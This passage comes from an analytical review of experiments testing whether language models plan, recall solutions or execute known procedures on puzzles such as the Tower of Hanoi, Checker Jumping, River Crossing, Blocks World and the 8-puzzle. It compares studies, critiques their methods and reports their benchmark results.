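| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers a side and almost every one with 16, but none with 15. Solution length can't explain this pattern. A few difficult moves can block a puzzle of one size and be absent from a larger one. Testing only 14 and 15 checkers would have produced what looked like an accuracy collapse.

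GPT-5.2's accuracy on its most difficult move in the 15-checker puzzle depended on where it started. When that move was the first one requested, the model got it right half the time. When it started two moves earlier and reached the same move as part of a longer answer, it got it right every time. The model could therefore execute the strategy at that point, but it often failed when the prompt had it start there.

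For the 195 moves with 13 checkers, o4-mini used 7 million tokens with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with voting and about 460,000 with one call per move. LEAD's full name includes "lookahead", but the software only counts how many of its eight-move continuations agree on the next move. It doesn't compare where different moves would lead, so this isn't planning in the sense used here.

### An environment that tracks the disks

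In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had a program do all the state tracking for the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without reasoning, moved disks by sending commands to the program, which blocked illegal moves and returned the new position each time. The models could also see all their earlier moves. The prompt included the three-disk solution as an example but no general strategy.

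Accuracy still collapsed, and with fewer disks than when the same models wrote out the whole solution at once. The models kept returning to positions they had already visited. With eight disks, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time when they returned to one.

The program supplied the correct position after every move, so the models can't have failed by losing track of the disks. They chose bad moves despite having correct information, as o4-mini did in most of its mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi.

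Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a solver that always took the shortest route and one that moved at random. With more disks, the models' choices became less like either solver's. The researchers conclude that the models follow fixed, highly probable patterns, which they call mode-like behaviour, and succeed only when the pattern happens to fit the puzzle.

The loops are good evidence that these models were not planning well. A solver that compares later positions should avoid returning to one it has already left without success, especially when it can see its earlier moves. But the loops don't show whether the models were recalling moves or executing a procedure. The fixed circuit can loop too, and its choices would then look neither optimal nor random. Earlier loops in the prompt may also have made further repetition more likely.

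The comparison with random play is weaker evidence. Any solver with consistent preferences, even a perfect one, differs from a random solver. The researchers also ran each test only once, so they observed many positions only a few times. If a random solver visits a position once, it has chosen one move there 100% of the time, which looks like a fixed habit. Larger puzzles have more positions, so this effect could account for some of the increase. The researchers connected only non-reasoning models to the program, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.

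### Where the strategy came from

MAKER and the experiment by Su and colleagues both gave the model a correct position and asked for a single move. MAKER made a million moves without error, while the model in the other experiment failed on small towers. MAKER also supplied a strategy, left out the history of earlier moves and used voting, any of which could have contributed to the difference. The step-by-step test of Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that dropping the history is not enough on its own, since that model worked from the current position and still began to fail at around eight disks.

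Voting can correct mistakes in following a rule, but not a mistake in the rule itself. With 21 disks, MAKER's clockwise circuit would build the tower on the middle peg instead of the target, even if every vote were unanimous and every move legal.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (coming up with a strategy) from execution, and say they tested only execution. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) likewise describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that MAKER's designers had to divide the task into steps by hand, which is unrealistic for most practical work. That limits where the method can be used but doesn't weaken the evidence that software can make a language model follow a known procedure reliably.

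Goal recursion can be split up in the same way. In an example from *Planning with Transformers* (2026), each prompt contains one instruction from a stack of unfinished goals. The model either replaces it with three smaller instructions or prints a move. Solving the three-disk puzzle takes ten prompts, seven of which produce moves. The prompts never include the positions of the disks. This is procedure execution by the definitions used here, although *Planning with Transformers* calls it planning.

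A model might have been able to supply MAKER's strategy itself. Meyerson and colleagues report choosing the rule that language models suggested most often when given no strategy. A model that proposed this rule and then followed it would have solved the puzzle without human instructions. But the rule is well known and probably appears many times in training data, so a model may only need to recall it.

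In a preliminary experiment, the same researchers let GPT-4.1 mini divide up the work. Some calls proposed ways to split a multiplication into two smaller problems, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The model chose the steps here, but it didn't have to invent a method, because ways of breaking up a multiplication are as familiar as the solution to the Tower of Hanoi.

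## Supplying or teaching the solution algorithm

If a model fails on large towers because it can't work out a method, giving it one should help. Shojaee and colleagues added a recursive procedure for the Tower of Hanoi to their usual prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. They argue as follows:

1. Finding a solution should take much more computation than carrying out a known procedure, because the solver has to search and check its results.
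2. With the procedure in the prompt, the models only had to carry it out.
3. Their accuracy did not improve.
4. So the models have trouble executing logical steps, and not only finding a strategy.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the researchers' broader claim that the models lack general problem-solving ability on planning tasks. If models fail at the same puzzle size when they no longer have to plan, poor planning may not have caused their original failures either.

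### Telling a model what it already knows

Critics pointed out that the models had probably memorised the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi. If so, including the algorithm in the prompt gave them no new information, and there was no reason to expect it to help.

Both sides can agree that the models executed the procedure unreliably, but they differ over what the original experiment measured. If the models were already using the recursion without being told, both experiments tested execution, and neither provides much evidence about whether a model can find a method.

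The models may also have ignored the pseudocode. The researchers added it to the standard prompt and told the models only that they "can use" it as a scratchpad. The prompt still required a complete list of moves for every solution the models considered, so a model that had stopped early because the answers were long would have had the same reason to stop when given the pseudocode.

Apple's version of the recursion also requires more bookkeeping than necessary. When the recursion moves a tower of n disks, the largest is always disk n. Apple's pseudocode looks up the top disk on the source peg to identify it, with a note to keep track of the top disk on each peg. A model that follows these instructions literally has to track state that the recursion doesn't need.

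The collapse point is also a coarse measure of improvement. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so halving the error rate per move shifts the collapse by only one disk. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles without the pseudocode. If its errors were independent and the pseudocode cut their rate by a quarter, it would have solved about 28%, and 25 runs per condition are too few to detect that difference reliably. The result is evidence against a large benefit, such as a tenfold cut in errors, which would have moved the collapse by about three disks.

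### The pseudocode for Checker Jumping

Shojaee and colleagues replied to the critics with a second experiment, on Checker Jumping. This puzzle needs fewer moves than Tower of Hanoi, models fail on it at smaller sizes, and its solution seems to be less well known. They reasoned that if memorisation explained the Tower of Hanoi result, giving models the algorithm for a less familiar puzzle should clearly help, but it made no meaningful difference.

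The test works only if the pseudocode contains a method for solving the puzzle. The pseudocode in Apple's appendix is a backtracking search that goes through the board from left to right and tries to move each checker one or two squares forward. It comes with a note to "use backtracking" and to check each move against the rules with a function called TryMove, which is never defined. The ordinary prompt already contained the rules for legal moves, so the main addition was the advice to go back when stuck.

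Finding the solution takes some searching even with two red and two blue checkers. The starting position is RR_BB, where the underscore marks the empty square. The only red move gives R_RBB. The search then slides the other red checker forward and reaches _RRBB, where nothing can move, so it has to go back. Later it explores a branch of five more positions that also leads nowhere. It tries 14 moves in all, eight in the solution and six wasted, and larger boards have more wrong turns.

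A backtracking search explores moves and rejects those that lead to dead ends, so it counts as planning by the definitions used here. Models in the Checker Jumping experiment therefore still had to find the solution, and the experiment did not test whether they could execute a known one.

A direct recipe exists. Red checkers move right, so only a red checker to the left of the empty square can move into it. If the checker just left of that square is red, it can slide in. If it is blue, a red checker immediately behind it can jump over it. There is therefore at most one legal red move and, by the same argument, at most one legal blue move, so the solver only needs to know which colour to move next.

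With four checkers a side, the order is one red move, two blue, three red, four blue, four red, four blue, three red, two blue and one red. For N checkers a side, the runs grow from 1 move to N, with three runs of N in the middle, and then shrink back to 1, with the colours alternating throughout. The total is N² + 2N moves, or (N + 1)² − 1, which is the minimum. Someone following this recipe never has to undo a move.

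A fair test of execution would give models a recipe like this one, which specifies every move. Experimenters would first ask the models for a method of solving the puzzle, to check that they didn't already know the recipe. They would also use puzzles short enough that occasional errors rarely make the answer wrong. With four checkers a side, the puzzle takes 24 moves, and a solver that gets 1% of moves wrong still completes all 24 correctly 79% of the time.

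The experimenters would also need to check whether the model had used the supplied algorithm. This is easy in Checker Jumping, because the same pattern works if blue moves first. They could supply the blue-first version and see whether the model's moves match it. If the moves matched and accuracy rose sharply, the model had probably lacked a method before. If the model followed the algorithm and still made many mistakes, that would support Apple's conclusion about execution.

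### Hints that helped

*Improving Reachability on Reasoning Puzzles*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, reports the opposite of Apple's result. When language and reasoning models were given simple algorithms as hints, their performance improved substantially, and their accuracy collapsed only on larger puzzles than it had without the hints.

The paper treats a puzzle as a reachability problem, in which the solver has to find a path from the start to the goal on a map of positions. A general method must work on any map. Breadth-first search, for example, visits every position one move from the start, then every position two moves away, and so on, recording each position it visits.

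The fixed circuit for the Tower of Hanoi needs only the current position and which disk moved last. The paper calls such methods low-complexity algorithms, in contrast to general algorithms that need more memory, more recursion and more operations that depend on earlier results.

The difference matters because a transformer can do only a fixed amount of computation before writing each token. A small network can apply a simple rule for the next move within that limit, but a more complicated rule needs a larger network or intermediate steps written out as text. The paper's theoretical result is that small transformers can express certain simple algorithms more easily than general search. This result is about what a network could compute with suitable weights, which training may not produce.

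The type of algorithm may explain why these hints worked and Apple's did not. For the Tower of Hanoi, Apple supplied a recursive algorithm, which requires the solver to remember unfinished goals. For Checker Jumping, it supplied a general search. A simpler rule might help even a model that already knows a method for the puzzle, because the model could use the rule instead of a more error-prone method. If so, improvement after a hint would not show that the model had lacked a method.

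Simple rules don't guarantee success, however. Models given Raju and Netrapalli's prompt, which supplied a rule based on binary move numbers, still failed on long lists of moves. MAKER's fixed circuit worked for a million moves, but MAKER also used voting and a separate model call for every move.

### What a correct program shows

Asking the model for a program is another way to separate knowing a procedure from executing it. Lawsen reported that several models could write a short program that solves the fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves.

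A correct program is good evidence that the model has a general procedure in some form, since a memorised list of moves for eight disks wouldn't be enough to write the program. This counts against the claim that models have no general method for the puzzle.

Writing a correct program for Tower of Hanoi does not show that a model discovered the procedure, because the program is in many textbooks and the model can reproduce it from training. It also does not show that the model can execute the procedure, because a computer runs the program. The model may not even use that procedure when it writes out moves. Similarly, Barbay describes computer science students who can repeat the solution in an exam without understanding it. A working program for an unfamiliar puzzle would be better evidence of problem solving.

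### The dispute over tools

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argue that when Apple gave models the algorithm and they still failed, they failed at execution in an unusually restrictive setting. The models could only write text, so they had to write out thousands of steps that a program could produce instantly. Khan and colleagues call the difference between what a model can do with and without tools the "agentic gap".

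Without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed on every non-trivial River Crossing puzzle, including one with five pairs and a three-seat boat. In some runs it answered that solvable puzzles were logically impossible. With access to Python, both o4-mini and the non-reasoning model GPT-4o solved puzzles with two to five pairs, usually by writing a breadth-first search.

In these smaller puzzles, the models chose a suitable search method and wrote the code for it, and the program then compared the possible crossings. Their success was therefore evidence that they could set up a search, but not that they could plan the crossings themselves.

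On a puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-seat boat, GPT-4o correctly ruled out an exhaustive search as too slow, but it chose a shortcut that didn't work. It then used Python to generate a complete but invalid solution and did not detect the error. o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it simulated the plan, found that it failed and switched to a routine that keeps each pair together. After checking that routine, it produced a correct answer.

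Khan and colleagues present this as success far beyond the size at which accuracy collapsed in Apple's tests. But with a four-seat boat, the solver can repeat one simple shuttle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved such puzzles without tools for as many as 100 pairs. Better evidence of planning is that o4-mini tested a strategy, rejected it and found another. That required some evaluation of consequences, although its final routine may have been familiar from training. The comparison rests on a few recorded conversations, so it can't show how often either model behaves this way.

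Shojaee and colleagues replied that tools would bypass the abilities they wanted to measure. They compared a model that uses a program to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the method. Programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so a model could pass with tools without showing any reasoning of its own.

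This is a fair defence of excluding tools from a test of step-by-step execution. But Shojaee and colleagues also appeal to the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding the language. That comparison also applies to their own supplied-algorithm test, because a model could carry out the recursion perfectly in text without understanding the puzzle.

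They also ask how a model that can't reliably follow steps could write complex code. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model could write a correct program without being able to follow the steps reliably, because a short program can generate the long list of moves. They concede that giving a model tools is informative when the program for a puzzle is unknown and the model has to develop one. Such a test would also address Khan and colleagues' objection, because a computer could carry out the long execution but the model would still have to find the method.

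### Training networks on a chosen procedure

No one outside the companies that build commercial models knows exactly which Tower of Hanoi solutions are in the models' training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small network from scratch on solutions they generate themselves.

In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained five kinds of network this way. Two were transformers (Pythia and a Mistral-style network), and the other three (Mamba, LSTM and GRU) have an internal memory of fixed size, however long the text. All five could move a pointer through the input and their own earlier text and read the token it pointed to. The researchers drew the disks' sizes at random from 1 to 100 for each puzzle.

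Each network was taught one of two procedures. In the iterative one, the network first works out whether the number of disks is odd or even by writing B and C alternately as it reads the starting stack. The result determines where the smallest disk goes first. The network then follows the fixed circuit and writes out the new position after every move, copying it from the previous one disk by disk.

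In the recursive version, the network writes the solution for one disk, then two, then three, building each list of moves from the one before without ever writing out the positions. It copies the previous list with pegs B and C swapped, adds the move of the next larger disk from A to C, and copies the previous list again with A and B swapped.

The table gives the largest tower that each network solved more than 5% of the time, with its accuracy at that size.

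| Network | Iterative version, trained on up to 8 disks | Recursive version, trained on up to 7 disks |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 12 disks (49%) | 8 disks (100%) |
| LSTM | 8 disks (100%) | 9 disks (83%) |
| GRU | 8 disks (100%) | 8 disks (100%) |
| Pythia | 8 disks (100%) | 7 disks (100%) |
| Mistral-style | 8 disks (100%) | 8 disks (87%) |

Mamba's 12-disk solutions are strong evidence of procedure execution. They contain 4,095 moves, about 16 times as many as the longest solution in its training data, so the model can't have recalled them whole. It learned rules it could keep applying, and those rules involve no lookahead.

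The 49% is the best result from ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the network's initial weights. The runs varied widely in how many 12-disk puzzles they solved, although Mamba got at least about 99.75% of individual tokens right in every run. A 12-disk solution takes over 385,000 tokens in this format, so an error rate of 0.25% would produce nearly 1,000 mistakes. If errors are independent, a network that solves 49% of the puzzles makes only about one mistake per 540,000 tokens. Networks that had learned almost the same thing could therefore get very different scores.

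Malach and colleagues conclude that the iterative version generalises better to larger towers. That holds for Mamba, but the LSTM, GRU and Mistral-style networks generalised beyond their training sizes only with the recursive version. The two versions also had different training limits, and some networks were trained with only three seeds, so the results don't settle which procedure is easier to learn.

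### Worked solutions are not always enough

Showing a network correct solutions doesn't guarantee that it learns the method. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* trained two small transformers, T5 and GPT-2, to predict the next position from the current position and the goal. The training puzzles had one to seven disks and used every combination of starting and target pegs.

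The best model solved one of nine held-out Tower of Hanoi puzzles of the trained sizes, a single-disk puzzle that takes one move. No model solved any puzzle with eight to ten disks. In Blocks World, the best model solved 97% of held-out puzzles of the trained sizes and 81% of larger ones.

The researchers attribute the failures to two features of Tower of Hanoi. Solutions grow exponentially longer as disks are added, and solving the puzzle requires recursion, which they say a direct mapping from one position to the next cannot represent. But the models failed even with two disks, which take only three moves, so long solutions can't be the whole explanation. A direct mapping does exist, because the current position and the goal together determine the next move on the shortest route.

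T5 and GPT-2 may have failed at Tower of Hanoi partly because they had too few examples. The dataset had only 42 Tower of Hanoi puzzles with one to seven disks, including the held-out ones, compared with 549 in Blocks World. Malach and colleagues could generate far more variety by changing the disk sizes. Their networks also wrote out the intermediate work, while T5 and GPT-2 had to produce each new position directly. Either difference could explain why their networks mastered eight disks. More examples alone might not have been enough, since T5 and GPT-2 also failed at Checker Jumping, which had 2,700 puzzles.

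### Teaching one instruction at a time

The researchers behind *Planning with Transformers* divided goal recursion into much smaller lessons. They trained a small transformer on pairs of instructions and correct responses, while software kept the stack of unfinished goals. The three-disk puzzle takes these ten pairs:

| Prompt | Instruction shown to the network | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move 3 disks, 0 → 2 | Add: move 2 disks, 0 → 1; move disk 3, 0 → 2; move 2 disks, 1 → 2 |
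| 2 | Move 2 disks, 0 → 1 | Add: move 1 disk, 0 → 2; move disk 2, 0 → 1; move 1 disk, 2 → 1 |
| 3 | Move 1 disk, 0 → 2 | Print: disk 1, 0 → 2 |
| 4 | Move disk 2, 0 → 1 | Print: disk 2, 0 → 1 |
| 5 | Move 1 disk, 2 → 1 | Print: disk 1, 2 → 1 |
| 6 | Move disk 3, 0 → 2 | Print: disk 3, 0 → 2 |
| 7 | Move 2 disks, 1 → 2 | Add: move 1 disk, 1 → 0; move disk 2, 1 → 2; move 1 disk, 0 → 2 |
| 8 | Move 1 disk, 1 → 0 | Print: disk 1, 1 → 0 |
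| 9 | Move disk 2, 1 → 2 | Print: disk 2, 1 → 2 |
| 10 | Move 1 disk, 0 → 2 | Print: disk 1, 0 → 2 |

The researchers trained the network on instructions from puzzles with one to 20 disks, but held back 15% of the distinct instructions. The network then solved every puzzle size in that range. The 20-disk solution has over a million moves, but the network had few distinct instructions to learn. There are six ways to choose a source and a target peg, so puzzles with up to 20 disks have at most 120 different instructions for moving a tower and another 120 for moving a single disk.

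This result shows that a transformer can learn the steps of a recursion well enough to apply them to instructions it has not seen. Mamba handled towers larger than those in its training, but the researchers didn't test whether this transformer could.

An earlier version had no stack, so the network had to write the number of the next instruction itself, which made the task much harder. The researchers trained it on puzzles with one to 15 disks and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. On average, it solved 92% of the puzzles with 5% of the instructions held back, 70% with 35% held back, and 41% with half held back. Most failures came from arithmetic on disk numbers or instruction numbers that were missing from training. When the researchers handled the arithmetic separately, the network solved puzzles of every size. Many of the failures were therefore in finding the next instruction,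 not in breaking a goal into smaller ones.

The same researchers also taught a network depth-first search, the type of backtracking that Apple supplied for Checker Jumping. At each point in a maze, the network listed the possible next positions, and software kept track of which to explore. It completed 449 of 450 searches in mazes it had not seen. Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model about 778 times larger, failed every search when the researchers put it in the same loop with instructions and at most one example. It usually made a mistake at the first step, whether or not it reasoned first. The small network had practised this exact format many times, so the comparison may reflect the value of that practice more than either model's ability to search.

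## Changed puzzles as a test of recall

Researchers can't see the training data of commercial models, so they test for recall by changing the puzzle and checking whether the model still solves it.

Experimenters can use changed puzzles to test for recall in two ways. They can keep the puzzle's structure and change whatever training would have made familiar, such as the wording. A model that has memorized only the usual text of the solution should then fail. Or they can keep the familiar appearance and change the solution, in which case a model that relies on memory should give the old answer. That mistake is more informative than an ordinary failure, because many things can make a model fail, but few would make it repeat a solution that no longer works.

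| Change | What success rules out | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New labels for pegs or disks | Copying the usual text word for word | Recall with the new labels filled in, any procedure, planning |
| Disguise as a different story | Recall that depends on the usual wording | Recall after recognising the puzzle, any procedure, planning |
| Irregular start | Recall of the standard list, and the fixed circuit if it fails from that start | Goal recursion, planning |
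| Altered rules | The standard list and the standard procedures, if the new rules defeat them | A known procedure for the variant, planning |
| A different puzzle | Relying only on knowledge of the Tower of Hanoi | Recall or a known procedure for the other puzzle, planning |

A model that solves the changed puzzle in any of these rows may still be following some kind of procedure. Failure rules out even less, since the model may have misread the rules or lost track of the pieces.

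### New labels for the same solution

Srivastava and colleagues designed *BeyondBench* to prevent models from reciting answers, and ran its 44 tasks on 101 models. For the Tower of Hanoi, the main text describes random starting positions and more than 10^18 distinct puzzles. The appendix specifies a much narrower set, in which all the disks start on peg A and must end on peg C. Only the number of disks (three to eight), the peg labels and the notation vary, which gives a few hundred versions by the paper's count.

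Relabelling is a weak test of recall because every version of a given size has the same solution once the solver swaps the names. The paper argues that memorising the solutions for three to eight disks would take about 10,000 bits, which it describes as substantial. But that is little more than a kilobyte, about the size of a long paragraph, and a model with billions of parameters can store that much.

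Most of the open-source models did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. They could have recalled the short solutions, or followed a procedure until they made a mistake. The checker also rejects any solution longer than the minimum, so a model that solved the puzzle with extra legal moves would have failed.

Srivastava and colleagues count learning a general strategy as legitimate and don't claim to exclude learned methods. They say that tasks with known algorithms test whether a model can execute a procedure correctly. On that reading, their Tower of Hanoi results are about execution and give little evidence about planning.

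### The Tower of Hanoi as a water filter

Vazquez (2023), in *Artificial Neuropsychology*, turned the Tower of Hanoi into a story about clean water. A crane operator has to move three filtration platforms, weighing 1, 2 and 3, from the first of three holes to the third in as few moves as possible, with the heaviest at the bottom. The crane can lift only the top platform in a hole. A platform breaks the one below it only if it weighs more than twice as much.

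That last rule makes this more than a disguise. Platform 2 may rest on platform 1, which the Tower of Hanoi would forbid, so five moves are enough:

1. Platform 1 from hole 1 to hole 2
2. Platform 2 from hole 1 to hole 2, on top of platform 1
3. Platform 3 from hole 1 to hole 3
4. Platform 2 from hole 2 to hole 3
5. Platform 1 from hole 2 to hole 3

The standard seven-move solution is still legal, but it is no longer the shortest.

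GPT-4 used seven moves every time. In a second version of the prompt, Vazquez added a hint that this was not a Tower of Hanoi problem and that the usual algorithm would not give the best answer. GPT-4 then used four moves and broke the rules every time. Five experienced programmers averaged 6.4 moves without the hint and 6.0 with it, and they never broke the rules. Since their average was below seven, at least one of them found a shorter solution than the standard one.

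GPT-4 seems to have carried the standard solution over to the new story, and to have had no alternative when the hint steered it away from that solution. With only three platforms, we can't tell whether it recalled the list of moves or applied the usual procedure. The spread of the scores also suggests only three runs per condition, and one of GPT-4's seven-move answers apparently left the water undrinkable. GPT-4 was not a reasoning model, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

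### Blocks World without the familiar names

*PlanBench*, a set of planning problems for language models, includes a version of Blocks World called "mystery Blocks World". It keeps the rules but replaces the familiar names, so a model cannot tell from the words that it is stacking blocks. Early language models did very badly on such problems, and some could not solve any. In 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1 on *PlanBench*, and Shojaee and colleagues cite that work as showing a significant improvement over earlier models.

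The best recent models can solve nearly all of the benchmark's problems. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of problems on average across four *PlanBench* tasks, including mystery Blocks World. Its scores varied little between tasks, so it must have solved most of the disguised Blocks World problems too. Connecting it to a system built around PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, made almost no difference. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than with that system, so recent models differ in how well they solve these problems unaided.

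*PlanBench* is also easy by current standards. Its Blocks World problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses a harder test, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. The test has 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains, including Blocks World, deliveries and elevator control. The models received the rules in PDDL and could not use tools, and a separate program checked their plans. A second version of the test replaces the names of all actions, objects and relations with random strings.

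| Solver | All tasks, normal names (of 360) | All tasks, random names (of 360) | Blocks World, normal names (of 45) | Blocks World, random names (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a planning program) | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

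DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models Apple relied on most, solved about 40% fewer tasks when the names were removed, and almost no Blocks World tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer. Conclusions about names and recall that were correct for early-2025 models may therefore not hold for models released a year later.

Random names don't always hide the puzzle. In its reasoning traces, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocks World and the box-pushing game Sokoban, but it never identified the other four. In each group of four, it solved seven fewer tasks with random names than with normal ones. If its success depended mostly on recognising the domain, the drop should have been larger in the group it didn't recognise. So neither familiar names nor recognising the domain explains most of its success.

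Gemini may still have used procedures. Corrêa and colleagues report that in Blocks World, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. That routine works from any starting position and doesn't require comparing alternatives. The models did best in domains with repetitive action patterns, and in one of the elevator tasks GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps. Sokoban allows less repetition, and one bad push can leave a box permanently stuck. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 Sokoban tasks with normal names, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu.

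The researchers conclude that frontier models might now be able to plan. In their field, planning means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, by any method. The results support the claim in that sense, but they are weaker evidence that the models look ahead.

### A hundred moves in one puzzle and four in another

Apple's own comparison uses two different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi before its first error. In River Crossing, it managed only about four valid crossings, and it failed even the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 crossings to solve.

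Shojaee and colleagues attribute the gap to training, since larger River Crossing puzzles are probably rare on the web. In the first version of his comment, Lawsen instead attributed it to how much search each move requires. River Crossing takes few moves, but the solver has to search among several options at every step and check them against the constraints, whereas a solver who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi has only one candidate for each of its many moves.

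In their revised paper, the Apple researchers accept that River Crossing offers more options per step. They reply that comparisons of computational difficulty describe what happens as puzzles grow, and that River Crossing has a far smaller search space at the sizes where models fail.

A program that tried every route would finish River Crossing with three actor-agent pairs sooner than a five-disk or eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, because River Crossing has fewer legal positions. If all three agents are on the same bank, the actors can stand on either bank, which gives 2 × 8 = 16 arrangements. If the agents are split between the banks, every actor has to be with their own agent, which gives six more. The boat can be on either side, so there are at most 44 legal positions. The five-disk tower has 243, and the eight-disk tower has 6,561.

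But this doesn't answer Lawsen's objection, because a solver that knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi doesn't search, so the number of positions makes no difference. The two explanations are also compatible, since a model has to search when it has no rule, and whether it has one probably depends on its training.

Neither explanation fully accounts for such an early failure. Apple's simulator recorded an error when a move was illegal, and a solver with no idea how to reach the far bank could still make legal crossings indefinitely if it checked each one against the rules. So besides failing to find the way across, the model was breaking the rules or losing track of who was where.

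After four crossings of any shortest solution to River Crossing, three agents and one actor are on the near bank, and the other two actors are on the far bank. There are ten ways to put one or two of the four people on the near bank in the boat, but only two are legal. One sends the actor back across, which undoes the fourth crossing. The other sends the two agents whose actors are already on the far bank. In the Tower of Hanoi, there are six ways to choose a source and target peg, and two or three of them are legal in any position. Checking a move there only requires comparing two disks, while River Crossing requires checking both banks and the boat.

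Later results count against the simplest version of the exposure explanation. Written solutions for 100 pairs must be very rare, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on that puzzle than on the one with five pairs and a three-seat boat. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues say the five-pair puzzle is hard because it has very few valid solutions, each requiring precise choices. They also suggest that the three-seat puzzle gets easier again with more pairs, which contradicts their own statement that those cases have no solution. Their explanation of the five-pair result doesn't depend on that mistake.

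*BeyondBench* gives another reason not to compare puzzles by size. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS on word sums, in which letters stand for digits, rose from 78% to about 90% as the sums grew longer, possibly because longer words supply more clues.

### Sliding tiles from random starts

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, used the 8-puzzle, in which the solver slides eight numbered tiles into order on a 3-by-3 grid with one empty square. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable positions, and the hardest need 31 moves. The researchers drew 50 positions at random across five levels of difficulty, so a model was unlikely to have seen the solutions. The solutions were short enough to keep answers well within the 64,000-token limit.

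The study tested GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B without tools, using three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the goal and the answer format, and the second added three worked examples. The third used the same three boards to demonstrate a simple search guided by how far each tile was from its goal position.

GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% of the puzzles with the first prompt, 22% with the second and 30% with the third. GPT-5-mini also solved 8% with the first but did worse with the other two, where it often declined to answer or asked for clarification. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle in total, and Llama solved none. Both failed mainly by making invalid moves.

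A demonstration of a search method helped GPT-5-Thinking on the 8-puzzle, but the search pseudocode supplied for Checker Jumping did not help the models Apple tested. The 8-puzzle prompt showed the method applied to actual boards, while Apple's prompt only outlined a method. The two tests also used different models.

The researchers then gave the models up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, starting from the last valid position. In the most helpful condition, they also explained the previous error and stated the length of the shortest solution. GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% in that condition. Its successful runs averaged 49 moves, when 21 would have been enough, and took 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens. Some of the extra moves probably came from the failed attempts, because each new attempt continued from where the last had broken off. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, trying again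 without an explanation worked just as well, and both reached 18%.

In the last experiment, software listed the valid moves, the model picked one, and the software made it. This repeated for up to 50 moves. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, and Gemini did so in 92% of runs. GPT-5-mini mostly used up its 50 moves without getting much closer to the goal. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to work out which moves are valid.

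The loops resemble those that Su and colleagues found on the Tower of Hanoi, and again suggest poor planning. But the test was harsh, because a run ended as soon as a position recurred. A model that made one bad move and took it back on the next call would have failed, even though taking it back is often the best next move.

The models also received only the current board and their previous move. The prompt told them not to reverse that move, so the lack of a longer history does not explain direct reversals. Any other loop back to an earlier board takes at least 12 moves, and the models had no record of earlier boards to help them detect one.

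GPT-5-Thinking did better when it wrote out the whole solution at once, so the one-move test cannot have measured only its ability to plan. It may have reasoned less when it had to name only one move, or it may have switched plans between calls.

The successes are more informative than the failures. Because the puzzles started from random positions, GPT-5-Thinking is very unlikely to have recalled the solutions to the 15 it solved in a single attempt with the third prompt. It must have searched or followed a general routine, such as completing the grid row by row. The failures show that these models were unreliable on a short puzzle with no simple rule for the next move, but they don't show that the models rely on recall elsewhere.

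### The missing test on the Tower of Hanoi

None of these experiments answers the question for the Tower of Hanoi itself. That would require comparing results on the standard puzzle with results on one that looks the same but has a different solution. Leaving aside an adapted task given to gpt-oss, there seems to be no sound published test of this kind on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026.

Two studies vary the start and goal positions, but neither design separates recall from the other methods. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses a prompt in which the disks can start and finish anywhere, but the prompt also includes guidelines from the model's reflections on earlier attempts, which could supply the method. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) gives models random starts and goals with three to five disks to estimate how much influence an agent has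 over its surroundings.

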